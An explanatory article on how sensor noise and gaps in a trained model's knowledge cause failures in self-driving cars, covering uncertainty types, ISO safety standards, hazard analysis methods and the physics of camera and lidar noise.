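# Sensor noise and gaps in a model's knowledge as causes of failure in learning-enabled driving systems

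## How noise and missing knowledge reach the wheels

A learning-enabled autonomous system is a machine that acts without continuous human control and depends on trained models for some essential function, such as recognising objects or choosing a steering angle. The self-driving car is the best-known example. Its engineers use many recorded examples to train a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable parameters, rather than writing rules for what a lorry looks like. They adjust the parameters until the network's outputs are close to the right answers.

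A car built this way can hit something even when no part of it has broken. One possible cause is sensor noise, which is any measurement error that makes a sensor's output differ from the true scene, whether random speckle in a dark image or a steady error in distance. Another is a knowledge gap, which is a situation, object or relation that the trained model has not learned well enough to handle. The two can also combine, as in the example of a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a straight road, with the sun low ahead and a stopped vehicle in its lane.

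### From the sensor to the brake

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and marks where the car can drive. Prediction estimates where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning computes a path and a speed for the car. Control converts the plan into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

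In the example, perception should report a stationary vehicle, say 100 metres ahead. Prediction should expect it to stay there, planning should produce a smooth stop, and control should apply the brakes. The car then slows, the vehicle appears slightly larger in the next image, and the chain runs again. The chain is a loop because every action changes the next measurement. If the system processes 30 images a second, as an Nvidia prototype did in 2016, a car moving at 20 m/s travels about 67 centimetres between images.

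Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply most of the data. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how they complement one another in its driverless taxis: lidar gives three-dimensional geometry, cameras capture signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera. Waymo has a commercial interest in its conclusion that cameras alone are not enough, because it has built its business on using all three. But the sensors do have different weaknesses, which matters a good deal in low sun.

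### One network or several

Instead of using four separate modules, engineers can train one network to do the whole driving task, an approach called end-to-end. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes the task as a single function that takes a very large input, such as an image, and outputs a few numbers for steering, acceleration and braking. The network learns this function directly.

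Nvidia's prototype is the standard early example. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa et al., 2016) describes a network of about 250,000 parameters that turns the image from one front camera directly into a steering command. The team trained it to match human steering in about 72 hours of recorded driving, some of it with glare from a low sun. Careful drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contained almost nothing about how to get back there, and a car trained only on them would slowly drift off the road. The team filled this gap with shifted and rotated images, each paired with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the finished system steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns between roads.

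However, it only steered, so it could not have stopped in the running example. To stop for an obstacle, a network must output a braking command or a planned path that includes speeds.

Few current systems are this simple. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many networks labeled end-to-end still compute object lists, maps or occupied areas along the way. They count as end-to-end because engineers train these intermediate steps together to improve the final driving plan. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo similarly explains in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the term describes how a network is trained, so a network with modules can still learn end to end. Waymo's system has three large modules. A fast one fuses sensor data into objects, a slower vision-language model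 interprets unusual scenes, and a third combines their outputs into a driving decision. During training, error signals flow back through all three.

A system's design affects how failures spread and how easily investigators can trace them. In a modular chain, a small early mistake can grow. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and then to a collision. Guan and colleagues add that engineers may tune a perception module to detection scores that have little to do with good planning. Still, an investigator can check whether the stopped vehicle was on the modular system's object list. The Nvidia network has no such list, and Bojarski and colleagues concede that they cannot clearly separate the parts that extract image features from the parts that steer.

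Waymo objects to pure pixels-to-steering networks on these grounds, and has added a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer cannot reject a path for running through a vehicle that has not been detected, so its usefulness in low sun depends on whether it senses the road independently. Waymo's account does not specify what sensor data the layer receives.

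### Three ways to miss a stopped vehicle

Suppose first that the stopped vehicle is an ordinary hatchback, and that sunlight scattering in the windscreen has turned the part of the image where it stands uniformly white. Even a model that is excellent at recognising hatchbacks cannot recognise this one, because the camera recorded no information about it. More training would not help, but lidar, radar or a camera that copes with a wider range of brightness might supply the missing information.

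If the sun goes behind a cloud and a long transporter carrying a wind-turbine blade takes the hatchback's place, the image is sharp and a human driver would brake without thinking. But the training data contained nothing of this shape, so the model labels the blade as part of the roadside or fails to detect it. A better camera would sharpen the picture, but the model still could not interpret the blade. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, call this a lack of generalisation, an unpredictable reaction to something the system has not encountered before.

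The last case is harder to classify. It involves the hatchback again, now in mild glare that reduces contrast slightly and would trouble no human. The model recognises hatchbacks in clean images and in most hazy ones, but it performs poorly on this particular combination of angle, colour and haze, and fails to detect the car. Burton and Herd call this a lack of robustness, meaning that the model behaves differently on similar inputs. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, trace it to the strong nonlinearity of neural networks, which allows them to approximate almost any relation between input and output but also means that a slight change in input can cause a large change in output.

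Engineers can tell these cases apart by cleaning up the image and running the model again and, separately, by training the model on more examples like the one it missed. Under mild haze, either step may be enough for the model to detect the hatchback, so noise and missing knowledge were both necessary for the failure. Only training helps with the turbine transporter, and only a better measurement helps with the white patch.

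The white patch is an extreme case. Real glare often leaves a faint edge or a shadow under the car, and a model that has seen many glare images may learn to use it. The Nvidia team's training set included glare images. So how much of a glare failure counts as noise depends partly on how good the model could have been.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty, which roughly match sensor noise and gaps in a model's knowledge. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces "aleatoric" to the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, and "epistemic" to the Greek word for knowledge. People attribute aleatoric uncertainty to randomness or ambiguity in the data, given the sensors available, and epistemic uncertainty to what the model has not learned.

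*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) brought aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty into wide use for images. In its street scenes, estimated aleatoric uncertainty rose at the outlines of objects and for things far from the camera, where the pixels are ambiguous. Epistemic uncertainty rose where the scene was hard for the model. When the model missed a footpath, only the epistemic estimate was raised there. The paper concluded that inputs unlike the training data cannot be identified from aleatoric uncertainty alone, so measuring noise would not be enough to catch the turbine transporter.

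Kendall and Gal also wrote that enough data can explain away epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Both claims need qualification. Aleatoric uncertainty can shrink if the car measures something more, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes. The white patch in a camera image may hide a vehicle or an empty road, and the image alone can't show which. Adding a radar echo removes much of the doubt without any change in the scene.

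The second problem, which matters more for driving, is that more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a toy case in which someone tosses a coin and hides it. All the training data come from place A, where the labels have nothing to do with the coin, but the model must predict the answer in place B, where it is whatever the coin shows. A billion more samples from A would leave the odds at fifty-fifty, while one clean sample from B would reveal the answer. If a small share of the data does come from B, the uncertainty eventually falls, but only after the dataset grows to roughly one divided by that share, or about a million samples for something that turns up once in a million.

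Road scenes are more closely related to one another than A and B are, so a network trained on lorries has presumably learned something that applies to odd lorries too. Even so, the result is a fair warning to a company that responds to every knowledge gap by driving more miles on the same roads. The model needs pictures of turbine transporters, and a fleet can't collect them on roads where there are none.

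The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not very firm. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, find the existing discussion incoherent and argue that two terms cannot cover all the quantities researchers care about. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, from ICLR Blogposts, lists definitions that contradict each other. It also cites an experiment by Mucsányi and colleagues in which, for each of twelve methods, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked inputs in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The terms are useful for saying whether an engineer intends to change the measurement or the model, but an uncertainty estimator's output is much weaker evidence of which one was at fault.

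Some engineering texts do not separate noise from missing knowledge. The FOCETA project, whose development method Bensalem and colleagues published in 2023, aims to let engineers keep updating the learned components of an autonomous system during its life. Its reasons for an update include imperfect knowledge in the models, noise in observations, contextual misbehaviour, new requirements and security threats. The noise appears in brackets straight after the imperfect knowledge, as if one explained the other. This is only a phrase in an introduction, but a team that took it literally would treat the white patch and the turbine transporter as one problem and retrain the model for both, which would be largely wasted work for the white patch.

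### When a wrong output becomes a misbehaviour

For safety purposes, a misbehaviour in FOCETA's term "contextual misbehaviour" is an unsafe or unintended action of the whole vehicle. A wrong model output is an error inside the vehicle, and many such errors never affect its motion. Bojarski and colleagues built this distinction into their simulator, which counted a failure only when the car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane. It did not count smaller steering errors that the network went on to correct.

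An error's outcome also depends on the combination of road, weather, traffic and vehicle state in which it occurs. If perception misses the hatchback in a single image at 100 metres, the car travels another 67 centimetres before braking. If perception misses it for three seconds, the car covers 60 of the 100 metres. The length of the gap also matters at much shorter durations. In simulated motorway driving, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found collisions in 27.3% of runs when the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. The controller contributed to these crashes because it treated the reappearing vehicle as a new one.

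The effect of a perception failure also depends on speed and location. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) gave a modelled car the same probability of perception failure in different settings. At high speed, failures on the open road reduced safety more than failures at an intersection. At low speed, failures at an intersection reduced it more. A perception system's error rate is therefore a poor measure of its danger without information about where the errors occur.

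Whether an upstream error affects driving also depends on how the planner responds. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how disturbances travel through driving systems, counts an upstream error as a cause of a planning error only if it can alter something the planner uses, such as the existence or position of an obstacle. Later stages may still damp or amplify the error. Misreading a hatchback as a van is usually harmless, since the car brakes for either. It also matters whether the system detects an obstacle that isn't there or misses a real one. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a phantom obstacle close ahead scores as dangerous on the usual collision measures, although its effect is needless braking.

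A car can also perceive correctly and still misbehave, which is more worrying. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested driving models that combine vision, language and action, using a situation very close to the running example. It ran each of 24 simulated reconstructions of road scenes with and without a stationary vehicle in the way, letting the model replan as it approached. The stationary vehicle raised front collisions from about one run in four to about four in five. Of 18 scenes that the model drove cleanly when the road was clear, 13 ended in a collision when the vehicle was there.

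Because an inserted vehicle might look artificial, the researchers designed a stricter test around vehicles already present in the recordings. The title's diagnosis, a gap between perception and action, fits the definition of a knowledge gap well. The model lacks the relation between a stopped vehicle ahead and the need to brake, so an engineer who inspected only its perception would find nothing wrong.

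### Broken parts, bugs and attacks

A car can also hit the hatchback because a camera cable has come loose, because a programmer confused metres with feet, or because someone has fired a laser at its lidar. These causes need different remedies. A loose cable is a fault, meaning that a part no longer does what its maker built it to do, and a repair fixes it. An ordinary software bug makes the program differ from what was intended, and a programmer can usually find the line responsible. But in the cases of the white patch and the turbine transporter, the camera meets its specification and the code runs as written. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on which Burton and Herd build, covers such hazards, which arise without any fault.

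Nolte and colleagues recommend analysing the dangerous behaviour first, without assuming a cause, and then asking whether an electrical failure, a sensor limit, a weakness of the learned model or a missing requirement produced it. This order makes sense because different causes can produce similar symptoms. A failing image sensor, for example, can produce speckle that looks like noise from a dark night. How the problem is spread across a fleet offers one clue to its cause. A damaged sensor affects one car, whereas a gap in the model's knowledge about turbine transporters will show up in every car that runs the same model when one blocks its lane. A software bug can also affect the whole fleet, so this clue alone can't distinguish a bug from a knowledge gap.

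Deliberate attacks differ from noise more in intent and timing than in effect. The motorway simulations with the vanishing vehicle modelled an attack on lidar, but losing an obstacle for half a second affects the controller in the same way if sun glare is the cause. Engineers can therefore learn something from the collision figures about natural failures of the same length. They cannot use the figures to estimate how often such failures occur, because glare depends on the weather, while an attacker can wait for the worst moment.

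## Listing the conditions that could cause failure

Engineers who want to prevent these failures start by listing the conditions that might cause them. Some are easy to list, such as low sun with a hatchback in the lane, because drivers are familiar with glare. It is harder to identify conditions that nobody on the team has encountered, and to decide which conditions to test first.

### Malfunctions and insufficiencies

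The main guide to this work is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). It deals with functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in specification or performance that can cause a hazard even when nothing is broken. Examples include a specification that leaves out an uncommon road sign and a sensor with too short a range. A triggering condition is a condition in the driving scene that exposes the weakness and sets off a hazardous reaction. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the insufficiency is the system's poor classification.

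An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic parts. It excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a part works when nothing is wrong with it (ISO, 2018), and assumes that the intended function is safe. An analyst therefore needs ISO 26262 to cover the loose camera cable and ISO 21448 to cover the glare. A separate security standard covers deliberate attacks.

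A dirty lens is harder to assign to one standard. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns each fault to a standard by its root cause. Contamination from outside falls mainly under ISO 21448 and a worn light detector under ISO 26262, while a cracked lens that lets moisture condense falls under both.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the split between the two standards because companies have to keep two sets of documents consistent. It also says it is unclear how the measures in ISO 26262 would validate a safety concept when the sensor data are noisy. ISO acknowledges that insufficiencies could be treated as systematic faults, but says they need separate measures. The dispute matters less for the list of conditions, since a team can record faults and insufficiencies in the same table.

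### From operating conditions to a test

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the nine normative clauses of ISO 21448, which run from specification to monitoring cars in use. The list comes out of the early clauses, and an engineer can build it in six steps:

1. State the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which the makers intend the system to drive. In the running example, these might be dry roads in daylight at up to 20 m/s, including sunrise and sunset. If the makers exclude low sun, the car needs some way to detect it and stop driving safely.
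2. List the system's functions, such as detecting vehicles ahead, measuring their distance, planning a stop and braking.
3. Look for triggering conditions that could upset each function.
4. Link each condition to an insufficiency and a hazard. Low sun exposes the camera's limited brightness range, perception fails to report the hatchback, and the car keeps its speed.
5. Rank the entries.
6. Give each entry a test with a pass mark.

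ISO 21448 addresses hazards (clause 6) before triggering conditions (clause 7), so analysts can also work backwards, for example from "the car does not brake" to the conditions that could cause it.

To rank hazards, ISO 26262 combines severity, probability and controllability (how well people could still avert the harm) into an integrity level. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports a simpler rule for ISO 21448, under which any hazard that rates above zero for severity or controllability counts as a residual risk. That rule can be used to pick out the entries that matter, but not to rank them. With no driver at the wheel, every entry in the running example can end in the same crash, so the entries have to be ranked by how often each condition occurs and how likely it is to hide the vehicle for too long.

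A pass mark must be stated in numbers. Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* gives a sample requirement that pedestrians on the road be detected within 10 metres, with at most half a second's delay and at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a miss. At 20 m/s, the car needs a much longer range. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², it travels 10 metres before it starts to slow and another 40 while stopping, so the perception system must report the hatchback at least 50 metres away. If the report comes at 40 metres, the car hits the hatchback at about 10 m/s.

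ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, set out the four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. The white patch in low sun belongs to Area 2. A turbine transporter that nobody on the team has imagined belongs to Area 3, and it moves to Area 2 once someone writes it down. Writing it down doesn't make the car safer, but it lets the team test for the transporter. Simulation can also find Area 3 cases. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a framework that flags any generated layout in which the navigation software breaks a safety limit.

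### Where to look for missing entries

Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, offer a more systematic search than writing down whatever comes to mind, which will probably produce a long list of bad weather conditions. They treat perception as a form of measurement and borrow the rule from measurement practice that engineers must identify and assess every source of uncertainty, random or systematic. They name seven factors for perception that uses supervised learning.

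Several of these factors arise during development. The definition of a concept may be vague. For example, developers may not have decided whether a trailer parked without its lorry counts as a vehicle. The recorded scenes may not cover the operational design domain. Image labellers may disagree or make mistakes. Even with good data, engineers remain unsure what the model has learned and what it will do on the road.

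Uncertainty can also come from distance, obstruction or poor light in the scene, or from the sensor's range, resolution, noise or calibration. Finally, the scenes and sensors in operation may no longer match those in training. Czarnecki's examples include fly splatter on a lidar, a miscalibrated camera and a new shape of car.

Each factor comes with some way to assess it. Disagreement among labellers suggests that a concept is vague, and Czarnecki notes that an image may need as many as six independent votes. Extra labels for lighting or obstruction let a team see which conditions its data cover. A sensitivity study shows how much a sensor property changes the model's output. On the road, the share of inputs unlike the training data indicates how far conditions have drifted.

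The factors also affect one another, so a condition on the list may result from an earlier factor. For example, a model might miss a road roller because the labelling instructions never said whether construction machines are vehicles, and the labellers marked rollers as background. Adding more images with the same labels would make the problem worse. Czarnecki and Salay's position paper has no measurements of how much each factor contributes, so it is useful as a checklist but can't be used to rank the factors.

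In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2020), Gansch and Adee proposed a category called ontological uncertainty for gaps in knowledge that nobody suspects. They limit epistemic uncertainty to gaps that the developers know about, and keep aleatory (or aleatoric) uncertainty as a separate category. In their example, observers who believe that the universe has only two planets learn of a third when the first two stray from their predicted paths.

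Here the uncertainty is in the developers' understanding of the car and its surroundings, whereas Kendall and Gal estimate the uncertainty of a trained network. A developer may know that turbine transporters exist even though the network's training data never included one. The gap is epistemic for that developer, but ontological for a team that has never thought of such a load.

Gansch and Adee argue that safeguards built into the car can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because engineers can build in only what they know. They expect more from observing cars in use. Their view of built-in safeguards seems a little too pessimistic. Czarnecki describes a second detection path that doesn't use machine learning and marks any space where the lidar finds a static obstacle. This path could stop the car for a turbine blade that no developer had imagined, though it might also stop the car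 for a plastic bag.

### The running example as a table

The table applies the six steps to a car with a front camera and radar. In every row, the resulting hazard is that the car does not brake in time for a stopped vehicle in its lane.

| Triggering condition | Functional insufficiency | Resulting error | Rank | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle in good light | Driving model has not learned to link a stopped vehicle with braking | Car keeps its speed although the vehicle is in plain view | 1 | Simulated approach with and without the vehicle |
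| Low sun straight ahead | Camera's brightness range is too narrow | White patch hides the vehicle | 2 | Track approach to a dummy vehicle at sunset, with and without radar |
| Dirt or insects on the lens | Specification does not require a clean-lens check | Blurred or blind area persists for the whole trip | 3 | Known amounts of dirt on the lens |
| Road roller, a class without a label | Labelling instructions omit construction machines | Model treats the roller as background | 4 | Label audit, then a test on corrected images |
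| Mild glare on a hatchback | Model is not robust to lower contrast | Vehicle drops out of some images | 5 | Recorded images with contrast lowered in steps |
| Transporter with a turbine blade | Training data contain nothing of this shape | Model takes the blade for roadside | 6 | Staged or simulated scenes with unusual loads |

The ranks are judgements that a team would revise with field data. The missing link between a stopped vehicle and braking comes first because it can cause failure without unusual weather or traffic. Low sun is common at certain hours and can hide the vehicle for seconds at a time. Mild glare is more common, but the hatchback's angle and size change as the car approaches, and at 30 images a second the model has 75 images between 100 and 50 metres in which to detect it. The transporter comes last because it is rare and often travels with an escort vehicle, but it should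 rank higher for a fleet working near a port that ships turbine blades.

The low-sun entry changes if the car has radar as well as a camera. ISO distinguishes a weakness that leads directly to a hazard from one that does so only together with a weakness elsewhere. With radar, the camera's narrow brightness range is the second kind. The car still fails if, for instance, the radar software discards echoes from stationary objects, so the team has to examine both weaknesses together.

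### Guidewords, fault trees and Bayesian networks

Experts can produce most of these rows in a meeting. Czarnecki calls for a perception version of the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which experts apply guidewords such as "no", "late" and "other than" to each function of a system. For the function "report the vehicle ahead", "no" leads them to the white patch, and "other than" leads them to a blade labelled as roadside. If they also apply "no" to the braking command, they identify the failure in the first row of the table, which a study of perception alone would miss.

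Guidewords take little effort and need no data, so they suit an early stage of analysis. They are good at producing deviations but much weaker at producing causes. A team can come up with "no vehicle reported" within minutes, but someone still has to think of a possible cause, such as a turbine blade. Guidewords also don't show how often these conditions occur, and Patel and colleagues note that results vary because the method relies on expert knowledge.

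A fault tree starts with the unwanted event, here a collision with the hatchback, and works down through "and" and "or" gates to root causes. It works well for broken parts and shows clearly where a single fault is enough to cause a crash. Gansch and Adee object that its gates are deterministic and that its focus on failures largely leaves out human factors and the normal performance of a working system. For example, mild glare makes the model miss the hatchback in some images but not in others, and a deterministic gate can't represent that. Researchers have added probabilities to fault trees, but Gansch and Adee still find these versions too limited for the dependencies in a complex system.

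Conditions that can make several sensors fail at once need particular care. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a vehicle once in a hundred approaches. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss it once in 10,000 approaches. If fog causes nearly all the misses in both, they both miss it almost once in a hundred. An analyst who multiplies the two rates without accounting for fog will underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of up to a hundred.

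A Bayesian network handles this more naturally. It is a diagram of causes and effects in which each effect has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes, so fog can be a common parent of both sensors' errors. Gansch and Adee give a small example with invented numbers. Of the objects a car meets, 60% are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are things the developers did not foresee. Perception reports nothing for 4.5% of cars and pedestrians but for 70% of the unforeseen objects. Overall, it then reports nothing about 11% of the time:

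0.6 × 0.045 + 0.3 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.1105

Unforeseen objects account for 0.07 of that total, or nearly two thirds of all missed objects, although they make up only a tenth of what the car meets. (The paper's probabilities for unforeseen objects add up to 0.9, so one of them must be wrong, but correcting it either way barely changes the result.) The 10% figure is a guess about things nobody has listed. The team can use it as a reminder to leave room for them, but not to identify them.

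Another drawback is that the tables grow exponentially with the number of causes. An error with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, needs 1,024 rows of probabilities, and experts cannot fill in that many by hand with any confidence.

A team with enough recordings can learn the probabilities from them. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, use such a network to map the limitations of perception in a given scene. Patel and colleagues point out that this method models a single scene rather than one that changes over time, and still depends on expert knowledge as well as real-world data.

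A learned network also cannot contain a condition that nobody has defined. To find such conditions, *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) combines a network with a p-value test, which measures how surprising the data would be if a given hypothesis were true. Experts study the scenes that the method singles out and suggest triggering conditions in them. The researchers then add these conditions to the network and test again. The method narrows the search, but a person still has to recognize the condition, such as a turbine blade, in the scene.

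Guidewords make sense before any data exist, fault trees suit hardware and backup systems, and learned networks make sense once the fleet has recorded enough failures to estimate probabilities.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

The road-roller and transporter rows raise questions about training data, which the two older standards were not written to cover in detail. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to the AI parts of a vehicle. It adds a causal model of how errors arise in those parts, a method for deriving their safety requirements, and a dataset life cycle that includes a safety analysis of the data. For the road roller, a team could turn "detect every vehicle in the lane" into requirements for which machines labellers must mark and how many images of each the dataset must contain.

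ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, so a team still needs a table like the one above before it can use the document. The document also does not set detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk because, according to ISO, applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. Each project must instead build its own argument that its AI parts are safe. ISO also says that the document does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. Most perception systems use these networks, so engineers have to work out much of the detail themselves.

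All three documents are under revision as of December 2026. The current edition of ISO 21448 dates from June 2022. ISO has marked it for revision and began a study of a working draft in July 2026. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains in force, but on 14 October 2026 ISO opened twelve-week ballots on draft replacements for several parts, including *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), on hardware, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), on supporting processes. ISO/PAS 8800 is still in its first edition, published in December 2024. A week before those ballots opened, ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements, as the first projects in a full ISO 8800 series.

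### What a review of the field found

Patel and colleagues searched for research on the safety of the intended functionality published between 2018 and 2023. They found 1,014 records and cut them to 96 by removing duplicates and unsuitable papers. They then dropped 44 as redundant or of limited value, which should leave 52, although they report 51. This removed nearly half of the papers that had passed the quality check, so the sample depends heavily on the reviewers' judgement. Their search also required the name or number of the standard, so it could easily have missed work on glare or unusual vehicles that used the vocabulary of machine learning instead.

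The reviewed studies link success to risk assessment, system design and testing. The main difficulties they report are unknown scenarios, sensor limitations, human factors and the complexity of the systems. The review's more useful finding is that much of the evidence is narrow. One study of weather effects covers only fog, a method that combines safety analysis with simulation is based on a single emergency-braking case, and a system for monitoring the operational design domain has not been tested in the real world. Several analyses draw on an accident database that covers only Germany.

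Patel and colleagues identify two gaps in the research: too little attention to human factors and no common criteria for judging safety measures. Without common criteria, if one company lists 50 triggering conditions and another lists 500, neither has an agreed way to show that its list is more complete.

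## Measuring and modelling sensor noise

To turn an entry such as "low sun" or "dirt on the lens" into a test, an engineer has to know how large the measurement error is, which part of the scene it affects and how long it lasts. These properties differ between cameras, lidar and radar because each measures a different physical signal.

### Cameras and the number of photons

During an exposure, light frees electrons in each pixel of a camera, and the electronics convert their charge into a number. The European Machine Vision Association's *Standard 1288* (EMVA, 2021) sets out the usual model of the noise in this process. Photons arrive at random, so the number of electrons varies even when the scene does not change. This variation, called shot noise, follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. A pixel that collects 100 electrons on average therefore varies by about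 10, the square root of 100. The electronics add read noise, which does not depend on the light, and rounding to whole grey levels adds a little more.

The variances of independent noise sources add up. Leaving out the rounding, the signal-to-noise ratio of a pixel is

SNR = S / √(S + r²)

where S is the signal and r the read noise, both in electrons. With r = 5, a signal of 100 electrons gives 100/√125, or about 8.9, and a signal of 10 gives 10/√35, or about 1.7. A sensor with no read noise would reach 10 and 3.2, so read noise costs about a tenth of the ratio in the brighter case and nearly half in the dimmer one. In bright light, four times as much light only doubles the ratio. In very dim light, the ratio grows almost in proportion to the signal.

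Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024), in *ISETHDR*, estimate that small pixels each collect only a few dozen photons from the darker parts of a night road in a 16-millisecond exposure. Suppose the road yields 30 electrons per pixel and a dark hatchback yields 24. The difference is 6 electrons, while the noise in a single road pixel is about 7 electrons. Averaging over 100 pixels reduces the noise to about 0.7 electrons and makes the car stand out clearly, but only if the errors in neighbouring pixels are independent.

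Some camera noise is correlated between pixels or depends on the signal. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) includes a term for banding, which shifts whole rows of pixels together, and *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) models noise that multiplies the signal as well as noise that adds to it. Heat also frees electrons in the sensor without any light, producing dark current. EMVA used to assume that dark current rises exponentially with temperature, but dropped this assumption because many modern sensors do not fit it. A team therefore has to measure a windscreen camera's dark current at the temperatures the camera will reach in a parked car in summer.

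### Glare, blur and image processing

The SNR formula counts every photon as signal, including sunlight scattered into the pixel by dust on the lens. Suppose the rear of the hatchback yields 1,000 electrons per pixel, the road around it yields 1,200, and stray sunlight adds 8,000 to both. The hatchback's SNR rises from 31 to 95, which suggests a better image, but the contrast between car and road falls from about 17% to 2%. If a pixel can hold only 9,000 electrons, both areas reach that limit and the car disappears into the white patch. Repeated images of the patch would show almost no random noise, because a full pixel gives the same value every time.

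Liu and colleagues trace flare to light scattered by dust, scratches and the edge of the aperture, and to reflections between lens surfaces. A surface with a modern coating reflects less than 1% of the light, and a stray reflection has to bounce off at least two surfaces to reach the sensor, so it usually carries less than a ten-thousandth of the original intensity. But a headlamp can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas near it, so a reflection with a ten-thousandth of its intensity would still be ten times as bright as those areas. Glare can also spread over the whole picture. In the lenses that *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (2025) examined, it lowered contrast, shifted colours and made existing blur worse.

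A longer exposure helps with shot noise but can make glare and motion blur worse. In night photographs and matching simulations by Liu and colleagues, cyclists became easier to see as the exposure rose from 5 to 40 milliseconds, but at 40 milliseconds flare from the headlamps behind them covered much of their outlines. A car at 20 m/s moves 10 centimetres during the shorter exposure and 80 during the longer one, which smears objects at the roadside much more than a vehicle straight ahead. Blur from the lens also varies across the image. Jakab, Barthel and colleagues (2025), in *SOLAS*, added a realistic lens to simulated fisheye images from a car and found that sharpness differed between the centre and the edges, so a test that blurs the whole image equally will be wrong for at least one of them.

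Processing inside the camera changes the noise again. Most colour sensors measure one colour at each pixel and estimate the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing or debayering. The camera may then smooth, sharpen and compress the image. All these steps mix information between pixels, so a random error in one pixel becomes a small blotch. EMVA warns that its linear method does not apply after debayering, denoising or sharpening. *ELVIS* (2025) leaves such artefacts out of its low-light noise model because they are specific to each camera's processor. That is reasonable for a general model, but a team with one known camera should measure the images its perception model receives.

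*Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras* reports that a simple linear model is no longer enough for a growing number of cameras. A companion document from EMVA covers cameras that have a nonlinear response or provide no raw data. Car makers can also use the *IEEE Standard for Automotive System Image Quality* (IEEE, March 2025), which covers noise, flare, flicker and dynamic range. *A review of IEEE P2020 noise metrics* (2022) explains that the standard's noise tests adapt older ones to fisheye lenses, scenes with extreme brightness differences and a wide temperature range.

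### Lidar in fog and in front of reflectors

A lidar measures how long each laser pulse takes to return. Fog droplets scatter the light in all directions. Some of it goes straight back to the sensor, which can then report points a few metres ahead where there is only fog. Light scattered elsewhere never reaches the target or never returns from it, a loss called attenuation.

If α is the attenuation coefficient of the air and d the distance, a share e^(−αd) of the light reaches the target. With α = 0.02 per metre and the hatchback at 50 metres, this share is e^(−1), or 0.37. The echo crosses the same fog on the way back, so the lidar receives e^(−2αd), or 0.14, of the echo it would receive in clear air. Using the one-way figure would overestimate the echo nearly threefold. At 100 metres the two-way factor is 0.018. This loss is in addition to the weakening of the echo with distance that occurs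 even in clear air.

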